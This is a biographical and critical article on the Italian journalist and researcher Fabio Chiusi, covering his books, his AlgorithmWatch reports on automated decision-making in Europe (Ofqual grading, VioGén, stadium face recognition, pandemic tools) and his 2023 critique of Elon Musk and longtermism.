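# Fabio Chiusi: from Italian technology journalism to research at AlgorithmWatch

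## Career: from Italian technology journalism to AlgorithmWatch

Fabio Chiusi is an Italian journalist, author and researcher who writes about how digital technology affects politics and people's rights. He reported on technology for about a decade before moving into research, and he has written several books, including critiques of online democracy (2014) and Elon Musk (2023). His best-known research is for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies and campaigns on how automated systems affect people and society. He led work there on the *Automating Society Report 2020*, then on Tracing the Tracers, a 2021 project on automated systems in the pandemic, and then on Automation on the Move, an investigation of EU-funded border technology.

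AlgorithmWatch studies automated decision-making (ADM) systems. An ADM system consists of software that makes or prepares decisions about people, together with the rules and institutions around it. For example, when a customer applies to a bank for a loan online, a program turns her income and payment record into a score, and bank policy requires the clerk to refuse anyone below a certain number. The ADM system consists of the program, the cut-off, the clerk's instructions and whatever means the customer has of complaining. It may use AI or only simple arithmetic.

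### Blogs and reporting

Chiusi, born in 1980, holds an MSc in philosophy of science from the London School of Economics. He kept two blogs, ilNichilista ("the nihilist") and Chiusi nella rete, a pun on his surname that also means "shut inside the net". *Ti odio su Facebook*, from the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, described ilNichilista as almost a daily analytic diary of what people were arguing about in the press and online, above all on Facebook.

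As a freelancer, he wrote for la Repubblica, one of Italy's main national dailies; L'Espresso, a newsmagazine; Wired Italia, the Italian edition of the American technology magazine; and La Lettura, the cultural supplement of the Corriere della Sera. He also wrote for Valigia Blu, a collective blog on news and politics. A 2021 biography from the organisers of the re:publica conference, *Fabio Chiusi*, still described him as Valigia Blu's technology-policy reporter, though he was already running projects at AlgorithmWatch. His work in journalism and at AlgorithmWatch overlapped for some years.

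Surveillance was an early theme in Chiusi's work. In January 2014, half a year after Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass spying by the US National Security Agency, he published *Grazie Mr Snowden* (Chiusi, 2014), a free ebook on the affair for Valigia Blu's readers. It describes how intelligence agencies tapped the phones of heads of state, copied traffic from undersea cables, accessed the databases of the big web companies, and deliberately weakened the encryption standards that protect bank transactions and private chats. In the subtitle, he promised to explain why the affair concerned Italy.

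A long article of 6 November 2017, *Elezioni americane e social network* (Chiusi, 2017), better shows how he argued. It appeared days after the US Congress held hearings on Russian propaganda in the 2016 presidential election, when much of the press was treating social media as a weapon Moscow had used against a democracy. Chiusi began instead with an American operation in Cuba. In 2010 the American development agency USAID was secretly preparing ZunZuneo, a Twitter lookalike meant to attract Cubans with sport and music and, once it had enough users, send them political content and bring them into the streets. It peaked at 40,000 users. He also cited a count by the political scientist Dov Levin, who found at least 81 American attempts to interfere in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, with Italy among the most frequent targets.

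He then turned to US regulation of political advertising, which he thought explained a good deal. The rules required other mass media to label paid political messages and name who paid for them. In 2010 Google asked the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, to exempt its search ads, and the commission agreed. Google relied on a 2002 decision about text messages, which were too short to carry a disclaimer. Facebook asked for the same treatment, comparing its ads to campaign stickers and skywriting. The commissioners split and had still not settled the matter when Chiusi wrote. When *Time* magazine reported in 2017 that Russian agents had bought Facebook ads, nobody outside the company could check.

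Facebook eventually traced about 3,000 ads, costing about $100,000, to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm". The Clinton and Trump campaigns had together spent $81 million on Facebook. Chiusi took that comparison from the researchers Shannon McGregor and Daniel Kreiss and concluded that personalised advertising by legitimate politicians was the bigger problem because there was so much more of it. That seems right about volume, but spending does not measure whose ads changed votes. His argument about disclosure is weaker. He thought labelled ads would probably have let reporters spot the Russian effort much sooner, but by his own account most of the propaganda spread through about 80,000 ordinary unpaid posts, which a rule on advertising would not have covered.

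By the autumn of 2019, Chiusi was writing more bluntly, now about face recognition. The full title of his Valigia Blu article *Intelligenza artificiale e riconoscimento facciale* (Chiusi, 2019) includes the claim that the society of digital surveillance "is no longer acceptable".

### The books of 2014 and 2018

Chiusi had written essays on WikiLeaks, hate speech and mass surveillance, but the book that Italian reviewers discussed was *Critica della democrazia digitale. La politica 2.0 alla prova dei fatti* ("A critique of digital democracy: politics 2.0 put to the test of facts"), which Codice published in 2014. A year earlier, the Five Star Movement, founded by the comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet consultant Gianroberto Casaleggio, had won about a quarter of the vote on a promise that citizens would soon make decisions themselves online. Chiusi wanted to know what such schemes had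 achieved in practice.

*Critica della democrazia digitale*, a review by the pseudonymous critic eFFe (2014) for the cultural magazine Doppiozero, describes Chiusi's method. He used only academic or independent sources, looked at national projects rather than local ones, and refused to make predictions. He compared three ideas of what the internet could do for democracy: the "hyperdemocracy" of Grillo and Casaleggio; "liquid democracy", which eFFe credits to the American writer Steven Johnson; and the "continuous democracy" of the jurist Stefano Rodotà, in which citizens take part between elections as well as during them. In each he found some confusion in the theory and a wide gap between theory and practice, which he attributed partly to unequal access to the internet and partly to politicians who did not want digital democracy to work.

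His cases include Iceland, where citizens helped draft a new constitution online, in a process that eFFe calls only pretend-collective, and parliament then shelved the draft. In Chile, a platform called Senador Virtual let people comment on bills but had little effect on the resulting laws. He also examined electronic petitions in Finland, Britain and the United States, and the Five Star Movement's online consultations. Hamilton Santià's *Democrazia digitale* (2014), a review in the national daily l'Unità, treats the turnout figures as the book's central point: users had many ways to take part, but only a tiny share used any of them. Chiusi's criticism went beyond the poor results so far. He thought the illusion suited people who wanted to change everything on the surface and little underneath. With the Snowden documents in mind, he also warned that tools meant to free citizens could equally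 be used to watch and manipulate them.

The error he was attacking is called technological solutionism, a term associated with the writer Evgeny Morozov. It means treating a social or political problem as a technical fault that a tool can fix. A town council is being solutionist if it responds to falling turnout with a voting app, even a good one, without asking why people stopped voting.

Both reviewers admired the book, and eFFe wrote that Italy had lacked one like it. He also had some brief reservations. Following the political philosophers Norberto Bobbio and Hans Kelsen, Chiusi insisted that democracy needs bodies between the citizen and the state, above all parties. eFFe suspected him of great nostalgia for them. The argument with anarchist thinkers such as David Graeber was short, and Chiusi himself conceded that it needed more work.

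Icelandic parliamentarians blocked a draft constitution, but that reflects on them and is poor evidence that the online drafting was bad. Chiusi also considered only national schemes, leaving out towns and city districts, where the stakes are clearer to participants and online participation might be expected to work best. His evidence does support the more limited claim that a platform does not by itself produce participation or oblige anyone in power to listen.

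In *Io non sono qui. Visioni e inquietudini da un futuro presente* ("I am not here: visions and anxieties from a present future"), published by DeA Planeta in 2018, Chiusi used episodes of *Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's television series about technology going wrong, to think about things that people already do. A contributor to Doppiozero who drew on the book listed some of them, including letting dating sites' algorithms choose partners (although nobody has shown scientifically that those algorithms are reliable), chasing a kind of digital immortality, and depending more and more on life online. Rightsdesk's *I'm not here* (2023), the publisher's summary for foreign buyers, gives the thesis as the idea that technological problems are "more than any other thing, human problems". This is sales copy, and the thesis is vague enough to be hard to deny. Still, it fits the 2014 book, because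 neither improving a technology nor destroying it would solve a problem that is fundamentally human.

### From reporting to research

Chiusi moved from journalism to research in 2017 and 2018, through work on election campaigns. He had been a fellow since 2014 of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Politecnico di Torino that studies computing and democracy. According to the Nexa Center, it began a project called "Persuasori social" ("social persuaders") in October 2017 with the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, a political research institute, and the Fondazione P&R, a foundation for digital policy. Chiusi coordinated the project, which the three organisations ran under the name Punto Zero. They presented the results in Rome on 30 May 2018.

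The project's main concern was the "dark ad", a social media advertisement that only its targets can see. Punto Zero's *Persuasori social* (2018) compares it to a television spot that changes with each viewer's politics and that some viewers never see. Donald Trump's digital director, Brad Parscale, had boasted of producing 50,000 to 60,000 Facebook ad variants a day. Chiusi and his colleagues noted that there was no proof that the ads had won Trump the election, but they worried that nobody could correct a candidate who lied in an ad that his opponents and the press never saw.

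They wrote up the state of the evidence, showed it to people with a stake in the matter, interviewed them one by one and brought them together in three plenary meetings. Fifteen people took part. They came from Facebook, Google, the communications regulator AGCOM, the trade unions, the press, campaign agencies and three political parties. The recommendations that came out were these:

- On personalised political ads, users should learn who paid, how much, and whom the ad was aimed at, and should be able to look up the whole campaign in an archive. Most participants wanted a law for this; a minority preferred self-regulation.
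- Nobody should ban microtargeting (the tailoring of messages to small groups by means of their data), and no law should rule on the truth of what people post.
- Parties should declare their use of bots, and platforms should label automated accounts, but bots should stay legal.
- Foreign interference and "filter bubbles" need no special measures, though platforms should hand researchers the data to study such bubbles.
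- Parliament should not stretch the old broadcasting rules on equal airtime, pre-election silence and opinion polls to cover the internet. It could scrap them and write new ones.

Punto Zero stated that these recommendations reflect the participants' views and not those of the research team, so they should not be read as Chiusi's programme. The two sets of views plainly differ in places: the researchers' own chapters treat ideological bubbles and disinformation as serious matters, while the participants were mostly unconcerned about them and blamed newspapers and television. One may also question the group's makeup, since two of the fifteen worked for the firms that sell the ads and the group opposed any ban on selling them. The parties represented were the Democratic Party, the Five Star Movement and Sinistra Italiana, with no one from the centre-right alliance that won the most seats in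 March 2018, while the project was still running.

Blitz Quotidiano's commentary *Social network fuori controllo* objected instead that the report was too uncertain and vague about equal airtime. This is partly fair. The participants were clear that the old rule made sense only while broadcasting frequencies were scarce. But they left mostly open what should replace it, beyond equal access for all politicians to the platforms' tools and a new law on conflicts of interest.

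Meanwhile, Chiusi was studying how parties used voters' data in the same election. Tactical Tech, an NGO that works on technology and society, commissioned studies of fourteen countries and regions, including one of Italy by Chiusi and the data scientist Claudio Agosti. Tactical Tech's *Italy*, a summary from June 2018, gives their main findings. The Five Star Movement's voting platform, Rousseau, had been hacked repeatedly. One breach exposed the data of more than 140,000 people, and some of the stolen data was put up for sale. The researchers considered it worse that members could not tell whether the people running the platform were tampering with the votes. Rousseau put into practice the hyperdemocracy discussed in the 2014 book, and its problems went beyond low turnout. Italian law did not require parties to disclose how they targeted voters online or what they spent on building voter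 databases. Chiusi and Agosti acknowledged that how the campaigns actually used such data remained largely unknown.

The summary also covers an experiment by Agosti's project facebook.tracking.exposed. The project set up six Facebook accounts that imitated users of different political leanings and recorded what the site showed them. The far-right account saw the least variety and the most repetition. Centre-left posts got the best exposure across all six accounts, although centre-left sources ranked only third in number of posts published. The researchers said they could not explain the difference without Facebook's own data. They nonetheless thought it convincing that such feeds affect how users perceive politics, which the experiment could not show because it used six automated accounts and no human readers.

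Chiusi next went to work in parliament. According to the University of San Marino's *Fabio Chiusi* profile, he was responsible for digital policy for the Quaestor of the Chamber of Deputies, Italy's lower house, during the eighteenth legislature (2018–2022). The Chamber elects three of its members as Quaestors, who oversee its administration and spending, draw up its budget and keep order in its buildings. Chiusi also wrote on technology policy for Valigia Blu during that legislature, so his parliamentary post is relevant context for those articles.

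In 2019 Chiusi returned to the LSE as a researcher for Polis, its media think-tank, which had started a project called JournalismAI to study how newsrooms were using artificial intelligence. Charlie Beckett (2019), the head of Polis, published the results that November, based on a survey of 71 news organisations in 32 countries. The University of San Marino lists Chiusi as an assistant researcher, but in the acknowledgments to the full report, JournalismAI's *New powers, new responsibilities*, Beckett thanks "lead researcher Fabio Chiusi" and keeps editorial responsibility for himself. The two descriptions could both be accurate if Chiusi did most of the research under Beckett's direction. The Google News Initiative, the company's programme for the press, funded the work, and two Google AI specialists advised on the design of the research. In his article of November 2017, Chiusi had criticised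 Google for seeking an exemption from the rules on labelling political ads.

He also teaches at the University of San Marino as an adjunct professor. His courses are "Journalism and New Media" and "Publishing and digital media", according to *Fabio Chiusi*, a later biography from the re:publica conference in Berlin.

### His present position

In May 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *Fabio Chiusi* page listed him as a Research Associate. Other biographies call him a project manager, which was his role on particular projects. AlgorithmWatch also still described him as a fellow of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, but that post has most likely ended, since the center's own *Fabio Chiusi* profile now lists him among its alumni, as Faculty Associate from 2014 to 2025.

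## The reports on automated decisions in Europe, 2020 and 2021

Chiusi's first big project at AlgorithmWatch was a survey of the ADM systems in use across Europe. AlgorithmWatch published it as the *Automating Society Report 2020* on 28 October 2020, together with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation that holds most of the shares in the German media group Bertelsmann. The first edition, in January 2019, had covered twelve countries. The second added Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland, and again had a separate chapter on the EU. Chiusi and his colleagues collected more than 100 examples of automation in use, with the help of over thirty researchers and journalists from the sixteen countries.

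The material consists of journalists' stories about single systems, researchers' country-by-country catalogue of the others, and comics artists' graphic novels based on some of the cases. Chiusi wanted the comics because he thought these systems affected everyone, including people who would not read a policy report.

Chiusi managed the project and was one of its four editors, with Sarah Fischer, Nicolas Kayser-Bril and Matthias Spielkamp. He wrote the introduction, which contains the overall judgement, as well as the Italian story and the Italian research chapter. He also co-wrote the chapters on the EU, with Kristina Penner, and the United Kingdom, with Tom Wills. Other people produced most of the national findings.

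### The grading algorithm

The introduction, *Life in the automated society* (Chiusi, 2020), opens in London in August 2020, with hundreds of students in Parliament Square chanting "Fuck the algorithm". The pandemic had closed British schools in March, and there were no final exams. Ofqual, the English exam regulator, had teachers estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils. It expected the estimates to be too generous, so it used a statistical model to bring them into line with earlier years' results.

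Suppose that twenty pupils at a school take A-level chemistry, one of the exams that decide university places. In recent years, a typical class of twenty there got two Bs, eight Cs, six Ds and four Es. This year the teacher thinks that Amina deserves an A and ranks her first. A model that fits the class to the school's past results would award no As. It would give Bs to the first two pupils in the ranking, Cs to the next eight, and so on, so Amina would get a B. She may be the best chemist in the country, but the only information the model uses about her is her rank. If she had ranked first at a school that usually gets four As, she would have received an A.

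Ofqual's real model also adjusted for how well the year's pupils had done in earlier exams, but it did so for the group as a whole, which does little for an exceptional pupil among ordinary classmates. George Constantinides, a professor at Imperial College London, called the adjustment problematic in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report*. He expected it to penalise schools that were good at helping weaker pupils catch up.

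When the A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. Wills and Chiusi (2020) write in *United Kingdom* that bright pupils at historically weak schools lost out, while private schools largely gained. The government soon dropped the grading model and used the teachers' grades. About twenty local councils also stopped using an algorithm that flagged benefit claims as possible fraud.

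Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Chiusi thought this let people off too easily, because officials had chosen the model and its assumptions and were responsible for the results. The Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* makes the same point.

If teachers were too generous, some of the 40% of grades that were lowered would also have been lower after a real exam, so the figure is not a count of mistakes. Jones and Safak (2020), in *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, thought that adjusting grades by algorithm could in principle have been an effective answer to a hard problem. Chiusi accepted that possibility but complained that poor design and oversight had wasted the fairness and comparability that automation might have offered.

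### Face recognition, secrecy and a few benefits

Chiusi mainly argued that automated decision-making (ADM) had gone from the exception to the norm in little more than a year. His main example was face recognition, which was nearly absent from the 2019 edition but had now appeared in schools, stadiums, airports and casinos. In Belgium, a police system was still "partially active" despite a temporary ban by the police's own data watchdog. Slovenia legalised police use of the technology five years after the police started using it.

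The Slovenian case also shows a weakness in the claim, because police there were using face recognition before the 2019 edition came out. So were the Italian police, whose system that edition had described. Some of the apparent surge must therefore come from researchers looking harder and covering four more countries. There were also new trials, but two editions of a catalogue are not enough to distinguish growth in the technology from growth in attention to it.

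Secrecy had hardly changed. The evidence on this point is stronger, because the researchers encountered secrecy directly when they asked for information. In Poland, anyone who reveals the workings of a system that looks for bank accounts used in crime can go to prison for up to five years. Spanish law requires audits of automated administration, including its source code, yet public bodies rarely share details. France has had a law on algorithmic transparency since 2016, but it has had little effect.

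Chiusi found "very few cases" with convincing benefits. One was in Portugal, where the health service began checking prescriptions centrally and automatically in 2016. Simões (2020) reports in *Automated verification of prescriptions helped crackdown on medical fraud* that a year later the system had flagged 20 million euros of fraud. A shorter version of her story from reframe[tech], a Bertelsmann Stiftung project, mentions one doctor who wrote 32,000 prescriptions in a year, and other prescriptions made out by dead doctors or to dead patients. Chiusi adds that the system "reportedly" cut fraud by 80% in a year. He is right to be cautious, because measuring such a fall requires an estimate of how much fraud went unnoticed before.

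His other main example was VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (AlgorithmWatch, 2020) explains that when a woman reports an assault, an officer fills in a form (39 items in one recent version), and a formula turns the answers into a risk score. The score determines her protection, from an occasional discreet check to a guard on her house. Officers may raise the score, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

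The best evidence that VioGén works is a 2017 study by the team of Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system. They measured its "area under the curve" at between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that the formula gave a higher score to a woman whose partner attacked her again than to one whose partner did not. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect formula 1, so by its own developers' measurements, VioGén ranks women by risk a good deal better than chance. Chiusi's statement that it "has helped protect many women" is plausible, but the study does not establish it, because that would take a comparison with similar police forces working without VioGén. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised on VioGén from the start, says nobody can know how many lives it has saved.

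The evidence against VioGén is just as hard to interpret. In 2018 a man killed his two young daughters seven months after the police had rated their mother's case as low risk. A leaked document showed that of fifteen women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor, fourteen had a low or "non-specific" rating. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of all the women who went to the police got those ratings. If it was also fourteen in fifteen, the ratings did not help predict who would die. If it was 99 in 100, the few women with higher ratings were killed at a much higher rate than the rest, as the formula predicted. Women with higher ratings also got more protection, which may be why fewer of them died. Killings are also rare, at about one for every ten thousand women who report.

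Later journalists have run into the same difficulty. In The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), López Ossorio says there would be more killings without the system. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes another woman the system failed, which is consistent with his claim.

### What a collection of cases can show

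Chiusi's boldest claim in the introduction is that the great majority of uses "tend to put people at risk" rather than help them. Cases can show that a kind of harm occurs, and often how it comes about, but not how common it is. The report's hundred-odd uses are not a random sample. Lawsuits and protests bring systems to researchers' notice, while a program that pays the right benefit to the right family seldom makes the news. In *Automating Society 2020* (Chiusi, 2020), the slides for a talk he gave that November, he more accurately limits the claim to the uses "recorded" in the report.

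AlgorithmWatch's plan for the project, *Automating Society Report*, shows that the organisation also meant to look for positive examples. That should have reduced the bias towards harmful systems without removing it. Secrecy creates a bias in the other direction, since it hides harmful systems as well as harmless ones.

Each system also counts as one case, however many people it affects. Estonia's automatic family benefits, which parents no longer need to apply for, reach families across the country, while a Polish pilot that rewarded bank clerks for smiling affected a few branches.

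Wills and Chiusi describe the app that EU citizens used to apply to stay in Britain after Brexit. Some applicants received only provisional status by default. Of 253 appeals decided by May 2019, about 91% went in the applicant's favour. This proves that the process made mistakes, but not that it was usually wrong, because people with a good case are the most likely to appeal, and 3.4 million people were eligible to apply.

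Chiusi acknowledged that the survey was "far from exhaustive" and wrote that a true judgement of the benefits and harms would need far more data. The report recommended public registers of all the ADM systems that public bodies use. These would help supply that data, and a complete register would let researchers draw a fair sample.

### The case for bans

Most of the recommendations concern openness and accountability, such as audits and access to data for researchers. Chiusi thought this would not be enough for some uses. He suggested that certain activities, perhaps including social welfare, should not be automated at all, and that governments should ban live face recognition in public places. The slides include an outright call to ban any face recognition "that might amount to mass surveillance".

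One of his reasons was that scrutiny comes too late. Activists can respond only to a system that is already being tested or used, and by then it may have infringed people's rights. This was also true of his own success stories, the most important of which is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Civil rights activists took the state to court, and in February 2020 judges in The Hague found that SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights and halted it. Sometimes even a timely objection fails, as when Poland's ombudsperson questioned the legality of the smile detector and a later pilot still went ahead.

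The SyRI ruling only partly supports Chiusi's position. The judges held that governments have a "special responsibility" to protect human rights when they use such systems, which implies that governments may keep using them. The ruling therefore supports safeguards more than it supports keeping automation out of welfare.

Chiusi separately argued that live face recognition would make constant surveillance by unknown watchers seem normal. This is the better reason for a ban. A camera used to find one wanted man has to examine every face that passes, and publishing the software's code would not change that. He also pointed to the technology's errors. Wills and Chiusi cite a University of Essex review of British police trials in which human checkers could confidently confirm only 8 of 42 matches. But developers can reduce errors, and a system that made none would be even more effective for mass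 surveillance.

The British chapter also includes the opposing view. Cressida Dick, then head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued that if algorithms could help find a potential serial killer or terrorist, almost all citizens would want the police to use them. Anyone arguing for a complete ban needs to weigh such benefits against the loss of anonymity, which Chiusi did not do.

His co-publisher emphasized how institutions use ADM systems. According to reframe[tech], this is usually what matters, and whether to use a system at all is the relevant question in only a few cases. That position is compatible with banning live face recognition, but it is hard to reconcile with broadly excluding ADM from welfare.

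### Face recognition in Italian football stadiums

*In Italy, an appetite for face recognition in football stadiums* (Chiusi, 2020) is about a plan to use the technology against racism. Early in 2020, after months of racist abuse of the black striker Mario Balotelli, sports minister Vincenzo Spadafora announced that new technology would help the police spot racist supporters in real time. The head of the top league, Luigi De Siervo, said face recognition now made it possible to catch them "one by one". The football federation also wanted "sonic radars", which could locate a shout in the stands and pick up private conversations. Clubs that installed the equipment would not be liable for what their supporters did.

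Chiusi looked into existing uses of face recognition at Italian stadiums. Naples had switched on 190 face recognition cameras in September 2019, and the next month video surveillance there helped identify 32 supporters, whom the authorities fined for breaking stadium rules. In Udine, a trial in June 2019 used S.A.R.I., the face recognition system of the Italian police, to look for banned supporters at the gates. Chiusi asked the club and the developer, a firm called Reco 3.26, for the results. The club referred him to the developer, which never replied. The league and the federation did not answer either, and the ministry confirmed only that it was working on "a series of tools". He also interviewed Antonello Soro, then head of the Data Protection Authority, who said the live version of S.A.R.I. lacked an adequate legal framework.

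The story documents well what was intended and the silence around it. It provides less evidence about whether the technology worked, because nobody would give him the data and the pandemic closed the stadiums before the plan could go ahead.

In 2021 the press reported that software first developed for face recognition would check social distancing at Rome's Stadio Olimpico during the delayed Euro 2020 tournament. A spokesperson for Sport e Salute, the state company that runs the stadium, denied this by telephone. AlgorithmWatch's *No face recognition at the Olimpico stadium in Rome for Euro 2020* quotes the promise of "no face recognition, and no biometric data treatment". AlgorithmWatch asked for documents to support this and received none.

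Five years later the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia published *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026). Sport e Salute had installed a face recognition system, bought from Reco 3.26, at the stadium in 2021. Whenever it was on, cameras took seven photographs of each person entering. The system kept the photographs for seven days with the ticket-holder's name, date and place of birth, and seat. After a crime, an operator could upload a suspect's picture and search for the closest matches.

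The dates do not show that the spokesperson lied. The denial covered the Euro 2020 matches, which began on 11 June 2021. Rijtano gives the year of installation but not the month, so the company may have installed the system after the tournament, or kept it off until the tournament ended. It is also unclear whether the software turned every face into biometric data on entry or only during a later search. The two accounts do show that a narrow denial, with no documents to support it, was a poor guide to what happened at the stadium over the next four years.

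The Data Protection Authority had approved an earlier system at the Olimpico in 2016, but it did not inspect the new one until August 2024. In March 2025 the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate that the new system complied with privacy rules. On 28 May the authority told his ministry that the system had no adequate legal basis, and the ministry suspended it the next day. This supports Chiusi's complaint that oversight comes late, but it also shows that a regulator could stop such a system under existing law.

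The suspension may not last, because on 4 August 2026 the government approved a decree on police use of face recognition in public places. According to Italian press reports, it would let venues photograph everyone who enters, store the photographs for seven days, and convert them into biometric data only after a crime. The decree was not yet in force when Rijtano wrote in September.

### Automation and the pandemic

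In August 2020, two months before the main report, Chiusi's team at AlgorithmWatch published a special issue, *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*. It dealt mainly with contact-tracing apps, which use Bluetooth to record which phones have been close together and warn users if someone they were near later tests positive. Researchers in Belgium, Denmark and Portugal doubted that the apps belonged in the report, because a person still made each decision. Chiusi included them and said in a footnote that the choice was contentious.

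He found no hard evidence that the apps worked. A review in a *Lancet* journal had examined 110 studies and found none showing that automated tracing reduced transmission. Two researchers at Trinity College Dublin had tested the apps' detection rules on a tram. The German and Swiss rules triggered no alerts, although about half the pairs of phones were less than two metres apart. The Italian rule caught about half of the close pairs, but also flagged about half of the distant ones, so it did no better than picking passengers at random.

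AlgorithmWatch then monitored such tools throughout 2021 in the Tracing the Tracers project. Chiusi wrote the summary of the *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report*, published that December. He concluded that there was not sufficient scientific evidence that apps, digital COVID certificates, AI or algorithms had been "central, fundamental, or even necessary" to an effective response. He was more worried by how governments, schools and employers had used the emergency to make surveillance routine. His examples include exam software that monitors students through their webcams and police access to contact-tracing data. He repeated his call to ban biometric recognition that amounts to mass surveillance, and said the ban should hold even in a health emergency.

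The full text, *Automating COVID responses* (Appelman, van Brakel and colleagues, 2021), gives some of the evidence. In Belgium, about a quarter of the population downloaded the contact-tracing app, but only 3% of infected people used it to warn their contacts. A team led by the Cambridge researcher Michael Roberts reviewed more than 300 papers on using machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans and found no tool good enough for clinical use.

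Chiusi also listed tools that seemed to have helped. He now accepted some evidence that the app used in England and Wales had helped contain infections, a change from his position in August 2020. A British algorithm called QCOVID identified 1.7 million people at high risk whom the health authorities had missed. The authorities asked them to shield at home, and about 820,000 of them got vaccinated earlier as a result. Other programs matched leftover vaccine doses with people who could take them at short notice.

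In the heading of his summary, Chiusi writes that automation "still saved lives", but in the text he writes that some uses "might have saved lives" and that nobody could quantify the effect. The more cautious claim fits the evidence better. QCOVID changed who got vaccinated first, but to know how many of those people would otherwise have died, we would need to know how many would have caught the virus while waiting their turn.

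## The 2023 book on Elon Musk and longtermism

In 2023 Chiusi published *L'uomo che vuole risolvere il futuro. Critica ideologica di Elon Musk* ("The man who wants to solve the future: an ideological critique of Elon Musk"). The 144-page book is a study of Musk's beliefs about the future and their origins, not a biography. Chiusi discusses the thinkers and science fiction that influenced Musk, including Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels and Iain Banks's *Culture* series. Its publisher, Bollati Boringhieri, had earlier published the Italian edition of *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who inspired many of Musk's fears about AI.

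Roberto Paura reviewed the book in April 2023 in *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo*. He quotes its main passages and mostly agrees with them, but he worries about where this kind of criticism leads.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Much of Chiusi's argument concerns longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism. Effective altruists use evidence to try to work out where a given amount of money or time will do the most good. An effective altruist with €10,000 to give might compare a new roof for the local theatre with about two thousand mosquito nets, which would probably save a life or two. She would buy the nets, even though they would go to people on another continent.

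Longtermists apply the same impartiality to distance in time. William MacAskill, the Scottish philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. If a child later cuts herself on the pieces, it makes no moral difference whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. He adds that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and that we can affect how their lives go. They cannot vote, lobby or trade with us, so he compares longtermism to the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage. He concludes that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, while "strong" longtermists hold the much more demanding view that it is *the* key priority.

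An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A plague that killed 99% of people today would leave about 80 million, who might eventually rebuild. Longtermists consider a plague that killed everyone far worse, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can save more lives on average than a hospital. Suppose a foundation can either build a hospital that will save 200 lives or fund research that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If ten trillion people will live in the future provided that humanity survives, the research saves ten thousand lives on average, fifty times as many as the hospital.

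Longtermists also ask how likely each danger is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI whose goals do not match ours. These figures are his own judgements, since there are no past human extinctions to base them on.

### Chiusi's argument

Chiusi starts from technological solutionism, which he had criticised in 2014 among promoters of online democracy. He argues that Musk's admirers extend it to the whole future of humanity, which they treat as one more problem "reducible to calculation, probability and mathematical axioms". On this view, humanity can solve the future only if engineers and scientists are in charge, and politics looks like an obstacle to progress. In *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower*, Cuenca and Caro similarly trace Musk's move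 towards illiberal politics partly to Silicon Valley's techno-solutionism, and say that he advocates rule by an entrepreneurial tech elite.

But Silicon Valley is full of solutionists. Paura thinks the book is most useful in explaining how longtermism sets Musk apart from Jeff Bezos or Mark Zuckerberg. There are good grounds for connecting Musk with longtermism. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that he shared a recommendation of *What We Owe the Future* and told his followers that it was worth reading and closely matched his philosophy. He had also co-founded OpenAI and given millions to research on the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

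Endorsing longtermism is different from acting on it, though. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, the year Bostrom published an early paper on existential risk and two decades before MacAskill's book, so he cannot have got the idea of settling Mars from MacAskill. Marx (2022), in *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*, wrote that Silicon Valley billionaires had taken up MacAskill's ideas. "Useful" may be the right word, since longtermism gave Musk a moral reason for plans he already had.

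By this argument, if the survival of the species outweighs everything else, a colony on Mars is valuable as a backup for Earth, and hostile superintelligence is among the worst dangers. Paura concludes that, for a longtermist, spending money on reaching Mars makes more sense than spending it on fighting climate change.

That does not follow from Ord's figures. A self-sufficient colony would help humanity survive an asteroid impact, which Ord considers very unlikely. It might do little against a hostile AI that could reach Mars, and Ord rates AI as the greatest risk. Longtermism therefore explains Musk's concern with superintelligence much better than his work on rockets.

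Chiusi's argument about regulation is the closest to his own work. Musk is broadly libertarian but wants governments to regulate AI. Chiusi points out that Musk nevertheless took no part in the debate on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and ignored the campaigns against discriminatory algorithms and biometric surveillance, including the live face recognition that Chiusi wanted to ban. Musk mainly supported what Chiusi calls vague declarations of moral principle, such as the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 principles for AI drawn up in 2017. Longtermism would explain this apparent contradiction, because someone who worries mainly about extinction has little reason to ask whether a welfare office's software treats claimants fairly.

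Chiusi exaggerates when he describes the Asilomar Principles as steeped in longtermism. Only the last five are listed under longer-term issues. Others call for privacy, and for automated court decisions that a competent person can check. If anything, this helps his case against Musk, who also endorsed the principles on privacy and courts but put little effort into them.

A commercial motive would also explain this behaviour, including Musk's silence on the AI Act. Tesla sells driver-assistance software, so rules on existing AI cost him money, while rules on superintelligence cost him nothing until somebody is close to building it.

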